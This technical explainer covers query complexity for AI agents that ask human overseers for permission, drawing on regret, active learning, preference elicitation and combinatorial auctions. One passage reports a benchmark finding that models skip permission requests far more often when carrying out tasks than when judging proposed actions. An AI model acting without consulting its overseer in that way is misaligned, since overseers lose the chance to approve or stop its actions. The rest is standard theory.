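# How many questions a safe agent must ask its human overseers

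## Agents that ask before acting, and how their questions are counted

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions to carry out a task, such as a program that edits files and sends email for its user, or a robot that moves around an office. Some designers build agents that ask a person, the overseer, before taking an action if they do not know whether it is acceptable. They do this because nobody can list in advance everything an agent should leave alone. But an agent that stops to ask at every step saves its overseer no work. Whether the design is practical therefore depends on how many questions the agent needs to ask (its query count) and how fast that number grows as the agent's surroundings become larger and more complicated.

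### The loop

Nearly all of these agents run the same loop. The agent observes its situation and picks an action that looks useful. It then checks whether it already knows enough to show that the action is acceptable. If so, it acts. Otherwise, it asks the overseer a question (a query), waits, works out what the answer permits or rules out, and chooses again.

Designs differ most in how the agent checks whether it can act without asking. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), the agent treats every change to its surroundings as forbidden until it knows that the overseer does not mind. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an action that the overseer showed to be safe in a similar situation is probably safe now, so the agent needs to ask only when it has seen no situation similar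 enough.

A third kind of check estimates the value of an answer. Cohn (2016), in *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*, defines the value of a query as the expected value of the agent's best decision after it hears the answer, minus the value of its best decision now. This quantity is never negative, because an answer that changes nothing leaves the agent where it was. The agent would therefore have no reason to stop asking unless it also weighed the demand on the overseer's attention. Cohn's example is an assistant that recommends housing in Boston. Even if the assistant has no idea how its user feels about high altitudes, asking is worthless because altitude does not matter among homes in Boston.

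The update at the end of the loop matters as much as the check, because it determines how many later decisions one answer can inform. A "yes" to "may I open this door?" covers only that door. *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011) describes an agent that learns more from each answer. The agent assigns a probability to each of many hypotheses about what the overseer values. When the overseer says what they would do in some situation, the agent multiplies each probability by the chance that a person with those values would have given that answer, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. One answer can therefore change the agent's plans in hundreds of other situations.

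Agents also differ in when they ask. Cohn and colleagues' agent can ask about situations it may never reach. The agent in Plaut and colleagues' model asks only about its current situation, so it can never ask more questions than it makes decisions.

Current AI agents follow the loop loosely. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios in which they could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. On a subset of the scenarios, the models also had to do the task themselves with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask less often when it did the task than when it judged a proposed action, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Three of the models also faced cases with explicit written rules and followed them almost perfectly, which is some reason to think a clearly stated check would help. Still, the mathematical results on query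 counts describe agents that, unlike these models, reliably ask when their check requires it.

### States, policies and regret

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their work with a robot that has to turn off a switch on the far side of an office. Taking the quickest path would dirty a clean carpet. Other paths require moving boxes that might hold something fragile, or opening a door that the overseer might want shut.

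A *state* is a full description of this office at one moment: where the robot is, which doors are open, whether the carpet is clean. Each variable in the description is a *feature*. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as stepping north or opening a door, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The *reward* is a number measuring how good it is to take a given action in a given state. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of the states, actions and rewards, together with the probability of moving from one state to another under each action. The value of a policy is the expected total reward from following it, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Much of the work on asking assumes that the agent knows everything about the MDP except what the overseer wants.

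*Regret* measures how much reward the agent loses by not knowing what its overseer minds. Suppose the carpet path takes 20 seconds, the way round takes 50, and the robot loses one unit of reward per second. If the overseer does not mind a dirty carpet, going round has a regret of 30. If the carpet is off limits, going round is the best available policy and has a regret of zero. The robot does not know which case it is in, but it can work out that its regret is at most 30 and that one question about the carpet would remove that regret. Minimax regret, the smallest worst-case regret that an agent can guarantee, builds on this reasoning.

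Papers differ in what they compare the agent with. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) compares it with the best policy under the overseer's true rewards. Plaut and colleagues compare it with the overseer. They define regret as the overseer's chance of completing the deployment without a catastrophe, minus the agent's chance. An agent with zero regret by this definition is as safe as the overseer, who may be fallible.

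### Kinds of question and what they cost

In a *permission query*, the agent asks its overseer whether it may do or change something, such as walk on a carpet, and the overseer answers yes or no. Pochampally distinguishes these queries from requests for a missing fact, such as which of two files with the same name the user meant, because an agent can know every fact and still lack permission.

In a *bound query*, the agent asks whether the reward for an action in some state is at least a given amount. Regan and Boutilier write it as "Is r(s,a) ≥ b?", where r(s,a) is the reward for action a in state s. They consider this less demanding than asking for the number itself. But the person must still judge the value of a single step numerically, which few people do naturally, so Regan and Boutilier suggest rephrasing the query as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. If b is the midpoint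 of the range that the agent still thinks possible, either answer halves it.

In a *comparison*, the overseer sees two outcomes or two courses of action and picks the better one. In a *demonstration*, the overseer does the task while the agent watches. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe a comparison as a choice between the two options shown, and a demonstration as a choice among all the courses of action the overseer could have taken. This helps explain why one demonstration can reveal so much, although the overseer has to produce the behaviour rather than just react to it.

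In an *action query*, the agent asks the overseer what they would do in a single state, and the overseer names one action. Cohn and colleagues call such questions "arguably quite natural" for a person to answer. The overseer in Plaut and colleagues' model also answers action queries.

In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) measured how long people took to answer some of these questions. Eighteen people taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a drink while the robot asked questions. On average, they took 3.3 seconds to say whether a motion was right, 7.2 seconds to answer a question about a feature ("can I pour at different heights?") and 24.1 seconds to give a demonstration. The average for feature questions falls to 4.1 seconds without the few cases in which a participant had trouble understanding and the experimenter stepped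 in. The robot had to act out a whole motion before asking whether it was right, so although that question was the quickest to answer, it took about 17 seconds from start to finish, the same as a question about a feature.

Researchers disagree about how much effort comparisons take. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) follows the usual view that they are a low-effort way for a person to correct a robot. *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) tested this view on 144 people. Half worked with a lunar-landing game, and they took longer to pick the better of two videotaped landings than to give one landing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or to fly the craft themselves. The other half worked with one-word image captions, and comparisons were not significantly slower for them.

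Much of this probably depends on how long the two options take to inspect. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed 419 seconds to choose between two long AI-written responses. A procedure in which they also marked individual passages took only 9% longer, presumably because they had already read the responses. The number of comparisons also grows faster than the number of options. Covering every pair among m options takes m(m−1)/2 questions, which came to 153 in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis. Participants in that study finished a questionnaire in a little over four minutes.

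A low query count therefore doesn't necessarily mean a light burden. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) show this with a program that learns to tell positive words from negative ones. They measured how long crowd workers took to answer, and used simulated annotators to count the questions the program needed to reach 75% accuracy. The last column below multiplies their answering times by their query counts.

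| Question | Seconds per answer | Questions needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one word out of four and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs by far the fewest questions, but picking one of four takes slightly less of the person's time. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit of information, while a richer answer carries more but takes longer to give. Papers also differ in what they count as one question. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, a single query can cover several features, each of which gets its own yes or no. Two query counts may therefore not be comparable if the overseer had to do different work for each.

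### How large an environment is

Suppose an office robot can take 10 actions in a world with 20 features, each with two possible values. There are several ways to measure the size of this environment, and they give very different numbers.

| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| States | Combinations of feature values | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 |
| Features | Variables in the description of a state | 20 |
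| Relevant features | Features that could affect the best way to do the task | 20 at most, often far fewer |
| Reward dimension | Separate numbers that fix the reward | 20 if the reward is a weighted sum of the features; 10,485,760 if every action in every state has its own |
| Richness of the policy set (VC dimension) | The most cases that the candidate rules can label in every possible way | For rules about one action: 21 if they compare a weighted sum of the features with a cutoff; 1,048,576 if any rule is possible |
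| Length of deployment | Decisions that the agent makes | 365,000 in a year, at 1,000 a day |

Each extra feature doubles the number of states, so a query count that grows with the number of states soon becomes unmanageable, while one that grows with the number of features does not. Asking only about relevant features can reduce the count further. In Zhang and colleagues' office, no sensible route to the switch would disturb the box or one of the doors, whatever the overseer permits elsewhere, so the robot has no reason to ask about either. In Merker and colleagues' simulated kitchen, where a robot arm carries a utensil past a stove and a person, four features matter and four objects are only distractions.

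VC dimension is the least intuitive of these measures. Suppose each candidate rule has the form "speeds below some limit are fine". For any single speed, one such rule allows it and another forbids it, but no such rule forbids the slower of two speeds and allows the faster, so the VC dimension is 1. A small VC dimension means that a few answers rule out most of the candidate rules. If the set contains every conceivable rule, an answer about one state gives no information about another. The length of deployment is a different sort of measure because it depends on how long the agent runs, not on its surroundings. Plaut and colleagues require the query count to grow more slowly than this length, so that the agent asks less often over time.

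Suppose the robot's overseer takes 10 seconds to answer each question, which is slower than the yes/no answers that Cakmak and Thomaz timed but faster than a demonstration. A robot that asks about every action in every state must ask 10,485,760 questions. Answering them would take about 29,000 hours, or 14.6 working years of 2,000 hours each. If the robot instead asks "what would you do here?" once per state, the answers would take about 1.5 working years. If it asks once about each feature, it needs 20 questions, which would take under four minutes to answer.

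Both extremes rest on strong assumptions. The figure of ten million is based on treating every case as unrelated to every other, which is hardly ever true of an office. The figure of 20 is based on the assumption that the overseer's view of one feature never depends on the rest. That assumption fails easily. Zhang and colleagues mention a user who does not mind open interior doors as long as the exterior doors stay shut. Weaker assumptions give figures in between. If only five features matter, but in any combination, asking about all 10 actions in each of the 32 combinations takes 320 questions and a little under an hour. If all 20 matter and the overseer's views depend on them two at a time, there are 190 pairs with four combinations each, so asking about all of them takes 760 questions and about two hours.

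The following sections explain what determines which figure is closer to the truth. Unless noted otherwise, the next five sections assume that the overseer answers correctly, although real people make mistakes and get tired.

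## The fewest answers that can settle a choice

Suppose an agent has narrowed its overseer's wishes down to N possibilities and then asks a yes/no question. The answer would be "yes" under some of the possibilities and "no" under the others, so one of the two answers leaves at least half of them open. In the worst case, the agent gets that answer every time. However it chooses its questions, it may still face at least N/2ᵏ possibilities after k answers, so it needs at least log₂ N answers to be certain of getting down to one. Put in terms of information, a yes/no answer carries at most one bit, and telling N cases apart takes log₂ N bits.

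In the office from the previous section, the overseer might allow or forbid a change to each of 20 features. That makes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possibilities, so the agent needs a minimum of 20 yes-or-no answers to tell them all apart, which it can achieve by asking about each feature in turn. Prior knowledge can lower this minimum. If the agent knew that exactly five features were off limits, only 15,504 possibilities would remain, and the minimum would be 14. Questions with more possible answers also lower it. An answer to "What would you do here?", with 10 actions to choose from, carries up to 3.3 bits, so seven answers could in principle separate all 1,048,576 possibilities.

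The same counting works for quantities. An agent that wants to know d numbers, each between 0 and 1, to within e has to pick one of 1/e small ranges for each number, so it needs at least d × log₂(1/e) yes/no answers. Learning twenty reward weights to within 0.001 takes about 200 answers. If every action in every state has its own reward, learning all 10,485,760 rewards to the same accuracy takes about 105 million answers, or roughly 145 working years at 10 seconds each. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) derives the same approximate rate, in bits, for rounding off d real numbers to reach an accuracy of e in economic bargaining.

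An agent can need far more answers than the floor, which counts only what the answers must tell apart. Sugiyama and Uchida (2026), in *Pool-based Active Learning as Noisy Lossy Compression*, treat the labels a learner collects as a compressed message. Their lower bounds have extra terms for overfitting and for how badly the learner's built-in assumptions fit the task. But the largest gaps arise when the agent has no question that splits the possibilities evenly.

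### Questions that halve the possibilities

Suppose a robot that carries drinks must learn the highest speed its overseer accepts, somewhere between 0 and 1 metre per second. It first asks whether 0.5 is acceptable. A "yes" puts the limit in the upper half and a "no" puts it in the lower half, and the robot then asks about the middle of the remaining range. After ten answers that range is 1/1,024 of a metre per second wide, so the robot knows the limit to within 0.001. This method is called binary search, and no other method can guarantee a range this narrow with fewer yes-or-no answers. Raising the speed in steps of 0.001 and asking each time could take 1,000 answers. Nisan and Segal describe the same gap between two ways of selling a single item. An auctioneer who raises the price in steps of ε may need 1/ε rounds, while a bidder who writes down one bid, rounded to the nearest ε, sends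 only log₂(1/ε) bits.

The robot can find the middle of a range of speeds because speeds come in an order, but most sets of possibilities have no such order. *Generalised binary search*, which Nowak (2009) analyses in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, works without one. The agent keeps a list of candidate rules. For each question it could ask, it counts how many candidates predict "yes" and how many "no". It asks the question with the most even split, deletes every candidate that predicted the wrong answer, and repeats until one is left. The method looks only one question ahead because planning the shortest possible sequence is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast way to do it for long lists.

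Nowak proves that the method needs at most a constant multiple of log₂ N answers under two conditions. First, there must be some mix of questions to which every candidate predicts "yes" about half the time. Second, the agent must be able to get from any question to any other in small steps, each of which changes the predictions of only a few candidates. In the best case that the theorem covers, every answer removes at least a third of the remaining candidates. A list of 1,048,576 candidates then takes at most 35 answers, compared with a theoretical minimum of 20.

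Small steps matter because they can give the agent a question that halves the list of remaining candidates. Suppose the agent knows of one safe situation and one dangerous one, and imagines gradually changing the safe one into the dangerous one. Every remaining candidate predicts "safe" at the start and "dangerous" at the end. If the candidates switch one at a time, then at some point half of them have switched, and a question about that point halves the list. An agent that has never seen a dangerous situation has nothing to change the safe one into, so it may have no such question to ask.

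### Hazards that are hard to find

Suppose that every speed is fine except for one narrow band, 0.001 metres per second wide, at which the tray shakes and the drinks spill. The band could be in any of 1,000 places, or there might be none. The floor for telling these 1,001 cases apart is ten answers. But if the robot asks "is this speed all right?", a "yes" rules out just one place. The robot then needs 1,000 answers to be sure there is no bad band, and about 500 on average to find one if it exists. The overseer's answers are so predictable that they carry very little information. If all 1,001 cases are equally likely, the first answer carries about 0.011 bits.

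Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005) turns this kind of example into a general lower bound. Suppose there is one rule, such as "every speed is fine", and N rival rules that each disagree with it in a different place. When the first rule is correct, each answer rules out only one rival. A learner that must handle all of these rules therefore needs at least N answers to identify some of them, however many cases it can choose from.

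Nearly all of the questions are needed to find the first dangerous case. If the bad band covered as much as a tenth of the range, about ten questions would find it, and binary searches for its two edges would take about ten more each, for a total of about 30.

Rare hazards are like the narrow band. Almost everything a competent agent proposes is harmless, so its overseer almost always says yes, and each yes teaches the agent almost nothing about where the exceptions are. Yet a robot that makes 1,000 decisions a day would still meet a one-in-a-thousand hazard about once a day. Learning theory usually judges a rule by the share of cases it gets wrong, which hides this problem, because a rule that calls everything safe would have an error rate of only 0.1%.

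*Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) has a similar result for harms that vary in size. A ReLU is a function that is zero up to a cutoff and then rises in a straight line, like damage that starts only above a certain load. If a ReLU depends on d features and is above zero in a share p of situations, a learner that can ask only about situations from a given collection needs on the order of d/p answers, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is because it has to find about d situations where the answer isn't zero. With 20 features and p = 0.001, d/p is 20,000.

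An overseer who volunteers one dangerous example saves the agent most of this work. Good guesses about where to look also help. If only 20 of the 1,000 places are plausible, 20 questions are enough. A question about many cases at once, such as "is any speed below 0.5 a problem?", would again let the agent halve the possibilities with each answer, if the overseer can answer it without checking each speed. All of these remedies help least with hazards that nobody has thought of, which are a large part of the reason for building an agent that asks.

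### What a learner saves by choosing its questions

The theory of active learning generalises these examples. The learner has a large collection of unlabelled cases and a set of candidate rules, one of which labels every case correctly. It must find a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of cases. A passive learner, which gets labels for cases drawn at random, needs on the order of d/ε labels, up to a logarithmic factor, where d is now the VC dimension of the set of rules.

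An active learner can skip any case whose label it can already work out. The simplest method, called CAL after its three inventors' initials, goes through the cases and asks about one only if two rules that fit all the answers so far would label it differently. The number of questions depends on how quickly such cases run out.

The *disagreement coefficient*, written θ, measures this. Take all the candidates that differ from the right rule on at most a share r of cases. Let D(r) be the share of cases about which at least two of these candidates disagree. Then θ is the largest value of D(r)/r over all r above ε. It is small when the nearly correct candidates all make their mistakes on the same few cases, and large when their mistakes fall on such different cases that some of them disagree about almost every case.

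If the remaining candidates are all within r of the right rule, at most a share θr of cases is in dispute. To bring the error down to r/2, the learner can be wrong on at most a fraction 1/(2θ) of those cases, which takes on the order of θ × d labels by the passive formula. Each further halving takes about the same number of labels, and about log₂(1/ε) halvings bring the error down to ε, so the total is on the order of θ × d × log(1/ε). *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) cites a lower bound of order θ × d, so in general a better algorithm could not remove the dependence on θ.

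For a speed limit, the nearly correct candidates are limits slightly too high or slightly too low. They disagree on at most a fraction 2r of the cases, so θ is 2. If there is no bad band, every band narrower than r is a nearly correct candidate, and together these bands cover the whole range, so D(r) is 1 and θ is 1/ε. If the correct band covers a tenth of the range, θ is 10, because at r just above 0.1 the candidates include tiny bands everywhere else. The table compares these three examples for an error of 0.001.

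| Right rule | VC dimension (d) | θ | θ × d × ln(1/ε) | Passive learning: d/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speed limit | 1 | 2 | 14 | 1,000 |
| A bad band covering a tenth of the range | 2 | 10 | 138 | 2,000 |
| No bad band, though one could be anywhere | 2 | 1,000 | 13,800 | 2,000 |

These figures omit constants and slower-growing factors, so they allow only rough comparison. In the last row, the active formula gives a larger count than the passive one, so it is no use there. The algorithm in Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni (2007), *A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, has a guarantee that never exceeds the passive count, but by the star argument no method can get much below 1,000.

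VC dimension barely differs between a speed limit and a band, so it cannot explain the gap. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, explain it with the *star number*, the size of the largest star that the candidate rules can form. The star number is 2 for speed limits and infinite for bands. For bands at least w wide on a range of length 1, it is about 2/w. Hanneke and Yang also proved that θ equals the star number under the least favourable distribution of cases. The star number is also infinite for rules that compare a weighted sum of two or more features with a cutoff. In the worst case, choosing which questions to ask saves few questions even for simple rules.

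Far fewer labels are needed when the cutoff is zero and the cases are spread evenly in all directions, so that half fall on each side. Dasgupta cites results showing that on the order of d × log(d/ε) labels are then enough. For 20 features and an error of 0.001, that is about 290, compared with 20,000 for passive learning. If the cutoff can move, the rule may separate only a small fraction of the cases from the rest, and the number of labels needed can return to 1/ε even with two features.

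A learner can avoid this if it may ask about imaginary cases. Sharma (2026) explains in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* that, for weighted-sum rules, such questions keep the number needed near d × log(1/ε) whatever the distribution of real cases. It helps to ask about extreme cases. For example, if a robot rarely carries loads heavy enough to cause harm, it can ask about an absurdly heavy one, get a dangerous example at once, and then ask about lighter loads to find where harm begins.

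Sharma also works out when a learner that can ask only about cases it has come across can do nearly as well. With a cutoff of zero, it can if the cases cover every direction or its opposite and no flat slice through the origin contains a positive share of them. If either condition fails, the learner may need on the order of 1/ε labels, even with unlimited cases to choose from. Even if both hold, it may have to look through an enormous number of cases to find the useful ones. An agent that can describe hypothetical situations therefore has an advantage over one that asks only about its present situation. But hypotheticals don't help with the shaking tray, because the bad band has no exaggerated version.

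*Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2012) proves that if labels are always correct and the VC dimension is finite, any passive learner can be turned into an active one that needs fewer labels than the passive one as ε shrinks, for every nontrivial right rule. This result is compatible with the star argument, though it sounds much more hopeful. If there is a band of fixed width, the learner has to find it only once, and after that it needs few extra labels to be more precise. If there is no band, a learner that guesses "no band" is right from the start, but it needs the 1,000 answers to know that it is right. An agent that acts only when it can show that an action is acceptable needs those answers too.

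### Preferences over combinations

An agent often needs to know how much its overseer values a combination of things, as with the user who accepts open interior doors only while the exterior doors are shut. Economists study this problem in combinatorial auctions, where people bid on bundles of items because some items, like a left shoe, are worth little without others. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) connects these auctions to learning theory by treating each item as a feature that is either present or absent. Asking what a bundle is worth is then the same as asking for the label of a chosen case.

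With L items there are 2ᴸ − 1 non-empty bundles, which is over a billion for 30 items. Nisan and Segal proved that if preferences may take any form, two people looking for the best way to share the items must reveal at least as much as a full list of one person's values for these bundles, however they exchange messages.

In their proof, the second person values each bundle at exactly what the first person, holding the full set, would lose by giving it up, so every division has the same total value. If the first person valued any one bundle slightly more, the division that gives them that bundle would become the best. Confirming that a division is best therefore requires information about every bundle.

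Accepting an approximate answer helps less than one might expect. Selling all the items as a single lot to the higher of two bidders always achieves at least half of the greatest possible value. Guaranteeing more than half takes, in the worst case, at least as many bits of communication as there are ways to choose half of the items, which is 184,756 for 20 items and about 155 million for 30. This bound applies to every kind of message, so better types of question would not avoid it.

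The number of questions can be very large even when the preferences are easy to write down. Blum and colleagues retell an example from the computer scientist Dana Angluin. A buyer is happy with any bundle that contains a matching pair of shoes, and also with one secret bundle made up of one shoe from each pair. The seller already knows the answer for every bundle with a pair in it, so the seller has to guess the secret bundle exactly to find it. For 40 shoes, this takes 524,288 questions on average, although 20 bits are enough to describe the bundle. So many questions are needed because, as with the shaking tray, the seller could have predicted nearly every answer.

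The agent needs fewer questions when features interact only in limited ways. Suppose an overseer's value for any combination of 20 features is a sum of one number per feature and one number per pair. There are then 20 + 190 = 210 numbers to learn, compared with 1,048,575 for all non-empty combinations. The agent can learn them with 210 questions by asking for the value of each feature alone and each pair together, then subtracting the two single values from each pair's value. (The previous section's 760 questions for pairs covered all four settings of each pair separately.) At 10 seconds an answer, 210 questions take 35 minutes. If the overseer can only say yes or no, and the agent finds each number with ten questions that each halve the range of possible values, the total rises to 2,100 questions, or about six hours.

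Allowing three features to interact raises the number of terms to 1,350. In general, if at most k features interact at once, the number of terms grows roughly as the kth power of the number of features, which is polynomial as long as k stays fixed. *Combinatorial Auctions with K-Wise Dependent Valuations* (Conitzer, Sandholm and Santi, 2005) shows that the number of questions needed about the value of bundles becomes super-polynomial once the size of the interacting groups grows with the number of items.

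Small groups help even if the agent doesn't know which features belong together. Blum and colleagues consider two people who each want certain small bundles of items. If the best division gives each person a particular bundle of four, a random division has a 1 in 256 chance of giving all eight items to the right people. Trying random divisions and keeping the best one therefore finds the answer reasonably soon, without anyone learning the full list of bundles that either person wants.

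Nisan and Segal show that finding the exact best division still takes exponential communication even if each extra item is worth less the more a person already has. The communication needed becomes polynomial under a stricter condition, that a higher price for one item never makes a person want less of the others. Real preferences may well be easier to handle than the worst case. In the experiments in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions* (Hudson and Sandholm, 2002), the share of the full information that the auctioneer had to collect shrank towards zero as the number of items grew. That is encouraging, but a small share of an exponential total can still be large. For example, a thousandth of the possible bundles of 30 items is more than a million bundles.

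### Choosing well without learning everything

An agent doesn't need to know all of its overseer's preferences to make the best choice. Blum and colleagues mention a collector who would pay $100 for a complete set but no more than $50 if anything is missing. If the only other bidder would pay at most $50 even for the whole set, the auctioneer may as well give everything to the collector and ask nothing further.

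In another of their examples, two people are each happy with any bundle of at least a certain size, except for one secret bundle of exactly that size. With 20 items, learning a person's preferences in full can take 167,960 questions because it means finding the secret bundle, while finding the best division takes about nine. A binary search gives the size that one person needs, and a few more questions identify a suitable bundle that isn't the secret one.

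Knowing one side's needs is just as useful. If one person will accept any of m known bundles, the auctioneer can find the best division by asking the other person m + 1 questions, however complex that person's preferences are, as long as extra items never make a bundle worse. A robot that knows three ways of doing its job, each of which uses up certain things, is in much the same position. It can ask its overseer four questions: what the remaining things would be worth after each of the three, and what everything would be worth if the job were left undone.

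Sometimes nearly all of the questions go towards a tiny improvement. Blum and colleagues construct a case in which everyone knows the basic value of every item, but each of two people has one secret bundle that is worth half a unit more to them than its basic value. With 20 items, finding the best division can take 1,048,575 questions. Every division has a total value of at least 1,048,575 units, and the best is at most one unit better, so an agent that can accept a loss of one unit doesn't need to ask anything.

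## Minimax regret: asking only what could change the decision

To know when to stop asking questions, an agent has to know how much it could lose by acting now. Minimax regret measures that loss without requiring a guess about which of the overseer's possible preferences is most likely.

Suppose an agent must choose between three options and knows only a range for what each is worth to its overseer. The *pairwise regret* of choosing one option over another is the largest amount by which the other could turn out to be better. The *maximum regret* of an option is its largest pairwise regret.

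| Option | Worth | Regret against A | Regret against B | Regret against C | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 10 | – | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 5 to 6 | 5 | – | none | 5 |
| C | −12 to 4 | 22 | 18 | – | 22 |

Minimax regret is the smallest figure in the last column, so the agent should pick B, which costs the overseer at most 5. (If the agent may choose at random, picking A with probability 5/11 and B otherwise brings the worst expected regret down to about 2.7.)

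Suppose the agent can ask one question, and it asks whether A is worth at least 5. If the answer is yes, it switches to A, which can be at most 1 worse than B, so the minimax regret falls from 5 to 1. If the answer is no, it keeps B, which nothing can beat, and the regret falls to 0. A question about C would be useless, even though the agent is far less certain about C, whose range is 16 wide. C is worth at most 4 and B is worth at least 5, so no answer could make C the right choice.

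The same definitions work for an MDP, where the options are policies and the unknowns are rewards. Write f(s,a) for the expected number of times that a policy f takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less. The value of the policy is then the sum of f(s,a) × r(s,a) over all states and actions, or f·r for short. If R is the set of reward functions that the overseer might have, then:

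- pairwise regret: PMR(f, g, R) = the maximum over r in R of (g·r − f·r)
- maximum regret: MR(f, R) = the maximum over all policies g of PMR(f, g, R)
- minimax regret: MMR(R) = the minimum over all policies f of MR(f, R)

### Worst cases and averages

An older rule, maximin, picks the option with the best worst case. In the example it also picks B. But if A were worth 4.9 to 10, maximin would still pick B because its worst case is 0.1 better, even though B could turn out to be worth 5 less than A. Minimax regret would switch to A, which could be worth at most 1.1 less than B. Maximin is also a poor guide to what to ask. In the original example, the agent can guarantee its overseer 5 before asking whether A is worth at least 5, and exactly 5 after either answer, so the question has no value under maximin. In their experiments, Regan and Boutilier found minimax regret to be a much better guide.

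*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes the main alternative, a Bayesian program that starts from a probability distribution over what the person might want. The program asks the question with the highest expected value of information, updates the distribution, and stops once the expected loss from acting falls below a threshold. If every value in each range above is equally likely, A is worth 5 on average and B 5.5. Asking whether A is worth at least 5 raises the expected value of the best choice from 5.5 to 6.5. Asking whether A is worth at least 5.5 does very slightly better. This fits the paper's proof that the best place to cut a range is always a point where two strategies are equally good, so the program has only a few cuts to compare. The question about C has no value by this measure either.

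The two approaches can disagree about unlikely cases. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that A is worth more than 5, asking about it gains only about 0.02 on average, so a Bayesian agent that values its overseer's time at more than that will take B without asking. But the maximum regret of B is still 5. Minimax regret is therefore the more cautious guide when the agent's probabilities might be wrong, but it can also lead the agent to ask about possibilities that nobody takes seriously.

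Chajewska and colleagues tested their program on the preferences of 51 pregnant women who were considering prenatal tests, a decision with 108 possible outcomes. Each question offered a choice between one outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. With the looser of two stopping thresholds, the program needed an average of only 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age. With the stricter one, it still needed only 5.9 to 9.0. The early questions were easy because the odds they offered were far from the point where the woman would have found the choice difficult. But the guarantee covers only the average loss. On a scale from 0 to 1, the looser threshold led to an average loss of 0.01 to 0.04 and a worst loss of 0.28.

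Their program also looks only one question ahead, which can make it stop too soon. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gives an example with six outcomes arranged in a ring. The user loves two neighbouring outcomes and dislikes the other four, but the agent doesn't know which two. It can take a fifty-fifty gamble on any neighbouring pair, or accept a seventh outcome worth about 0.75 for certain. Even if it learns that the user loves one particular outcome, the best gamble is worth only 0.725 on average. No single answer changes the decision, so a program that looks one question ahead asks nothing and takes the 0.75. Two or three answers would have identified the pair and raised the value to about 0.95.

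Boutilier's solution treats the interview as a decision problem of its own. The hidden state is what the user wants, each question carries a penalty, and the agent plans several questions ahead. An example with just four outcomes took over three hours of computing in advance, and because the solution was approximate, the agent frequently went round in loops or asked nonsensical questions. Minimax regret takes less computation to keep the agent from stopping too early in the ring example. The certain outcome there could be worth as little as 0.7 and the right gamble as much as 1, so an agent that tracks its maximum regret has a reason to go on asking, because it might be losing 0.3.

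### How Regan and Boutilier's agent picks its questions

Regan and Boutilier's agent knows everything about its MDP except the rewards, for which it starts with a range each. It then repeats these steps:

1. It keeps the *feasible reward set* R, which contains every reward function that fits the starting ranges and all the answers so far.
2. It proposes a policy. An imaginary adversary replies with the reward function in R, and the rival policy, that make the proposal look worst.
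3. It adds the reply to a list, finds the policy whose worst loss on the list is smallest, and proposes that one. When the adversary has no reply worse than those already on the list, the agent has found the minimax-regret policy.
4. If the maximum regret of this policy is low enough, the agent stops asking and acts. Otherwise it picks one reward and asks a bound query ("is r(s,a) at least b?"), with b at the midpoint of the range.
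5. It removes from R every reward function that contradicts the answer, and starts again.

The third step, called *constraint generation*, saves the agent from checking infinitely many reward functions. In the three-option example, the list might start with a case in which A is worth 0 and B is worth 6. The agent proposes B. The adversary adds a case in which A is worth 10 and B is worth 5. Over these two cases, A could lose 6 and B could lose 5, so the agent proposes B again. The search ends after two cases because the adversary can find no case in which B loses more than 5.

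Regan and Boutilier compare two rules for picking the reward to ask about. "Halve largest gap" picks the reward with the widest range, so in the example it asks the useless question about C. "Current solution" first multiplies the width of each range by how often the agent's proposed policy, or the adversary's rival policy, would take the corresponding action. C now scores zero because neither policy takes it. A has a range of 10 and B a range of 1, so the agent asks whether A is worth at least 5.

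In 20 randomly generated MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each, the agent had a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 queries and could prove that its policy was optimal after fewer than 100. When it finished, 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. A more realistic task, dividing computing resources among several users, had 900 state-action pairs. About 200 queries were enough, and the agent asked about only 12% of the pairs, with roughly two queries for each. If each answer takes 10 seconds, 200 queries take 33 minutes of the overseer's time, while learning all 900 rewards to within a thousandth of their range would take 9,000 answers, or 25 hours.

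### Why proving a policy good takes longer than finding it

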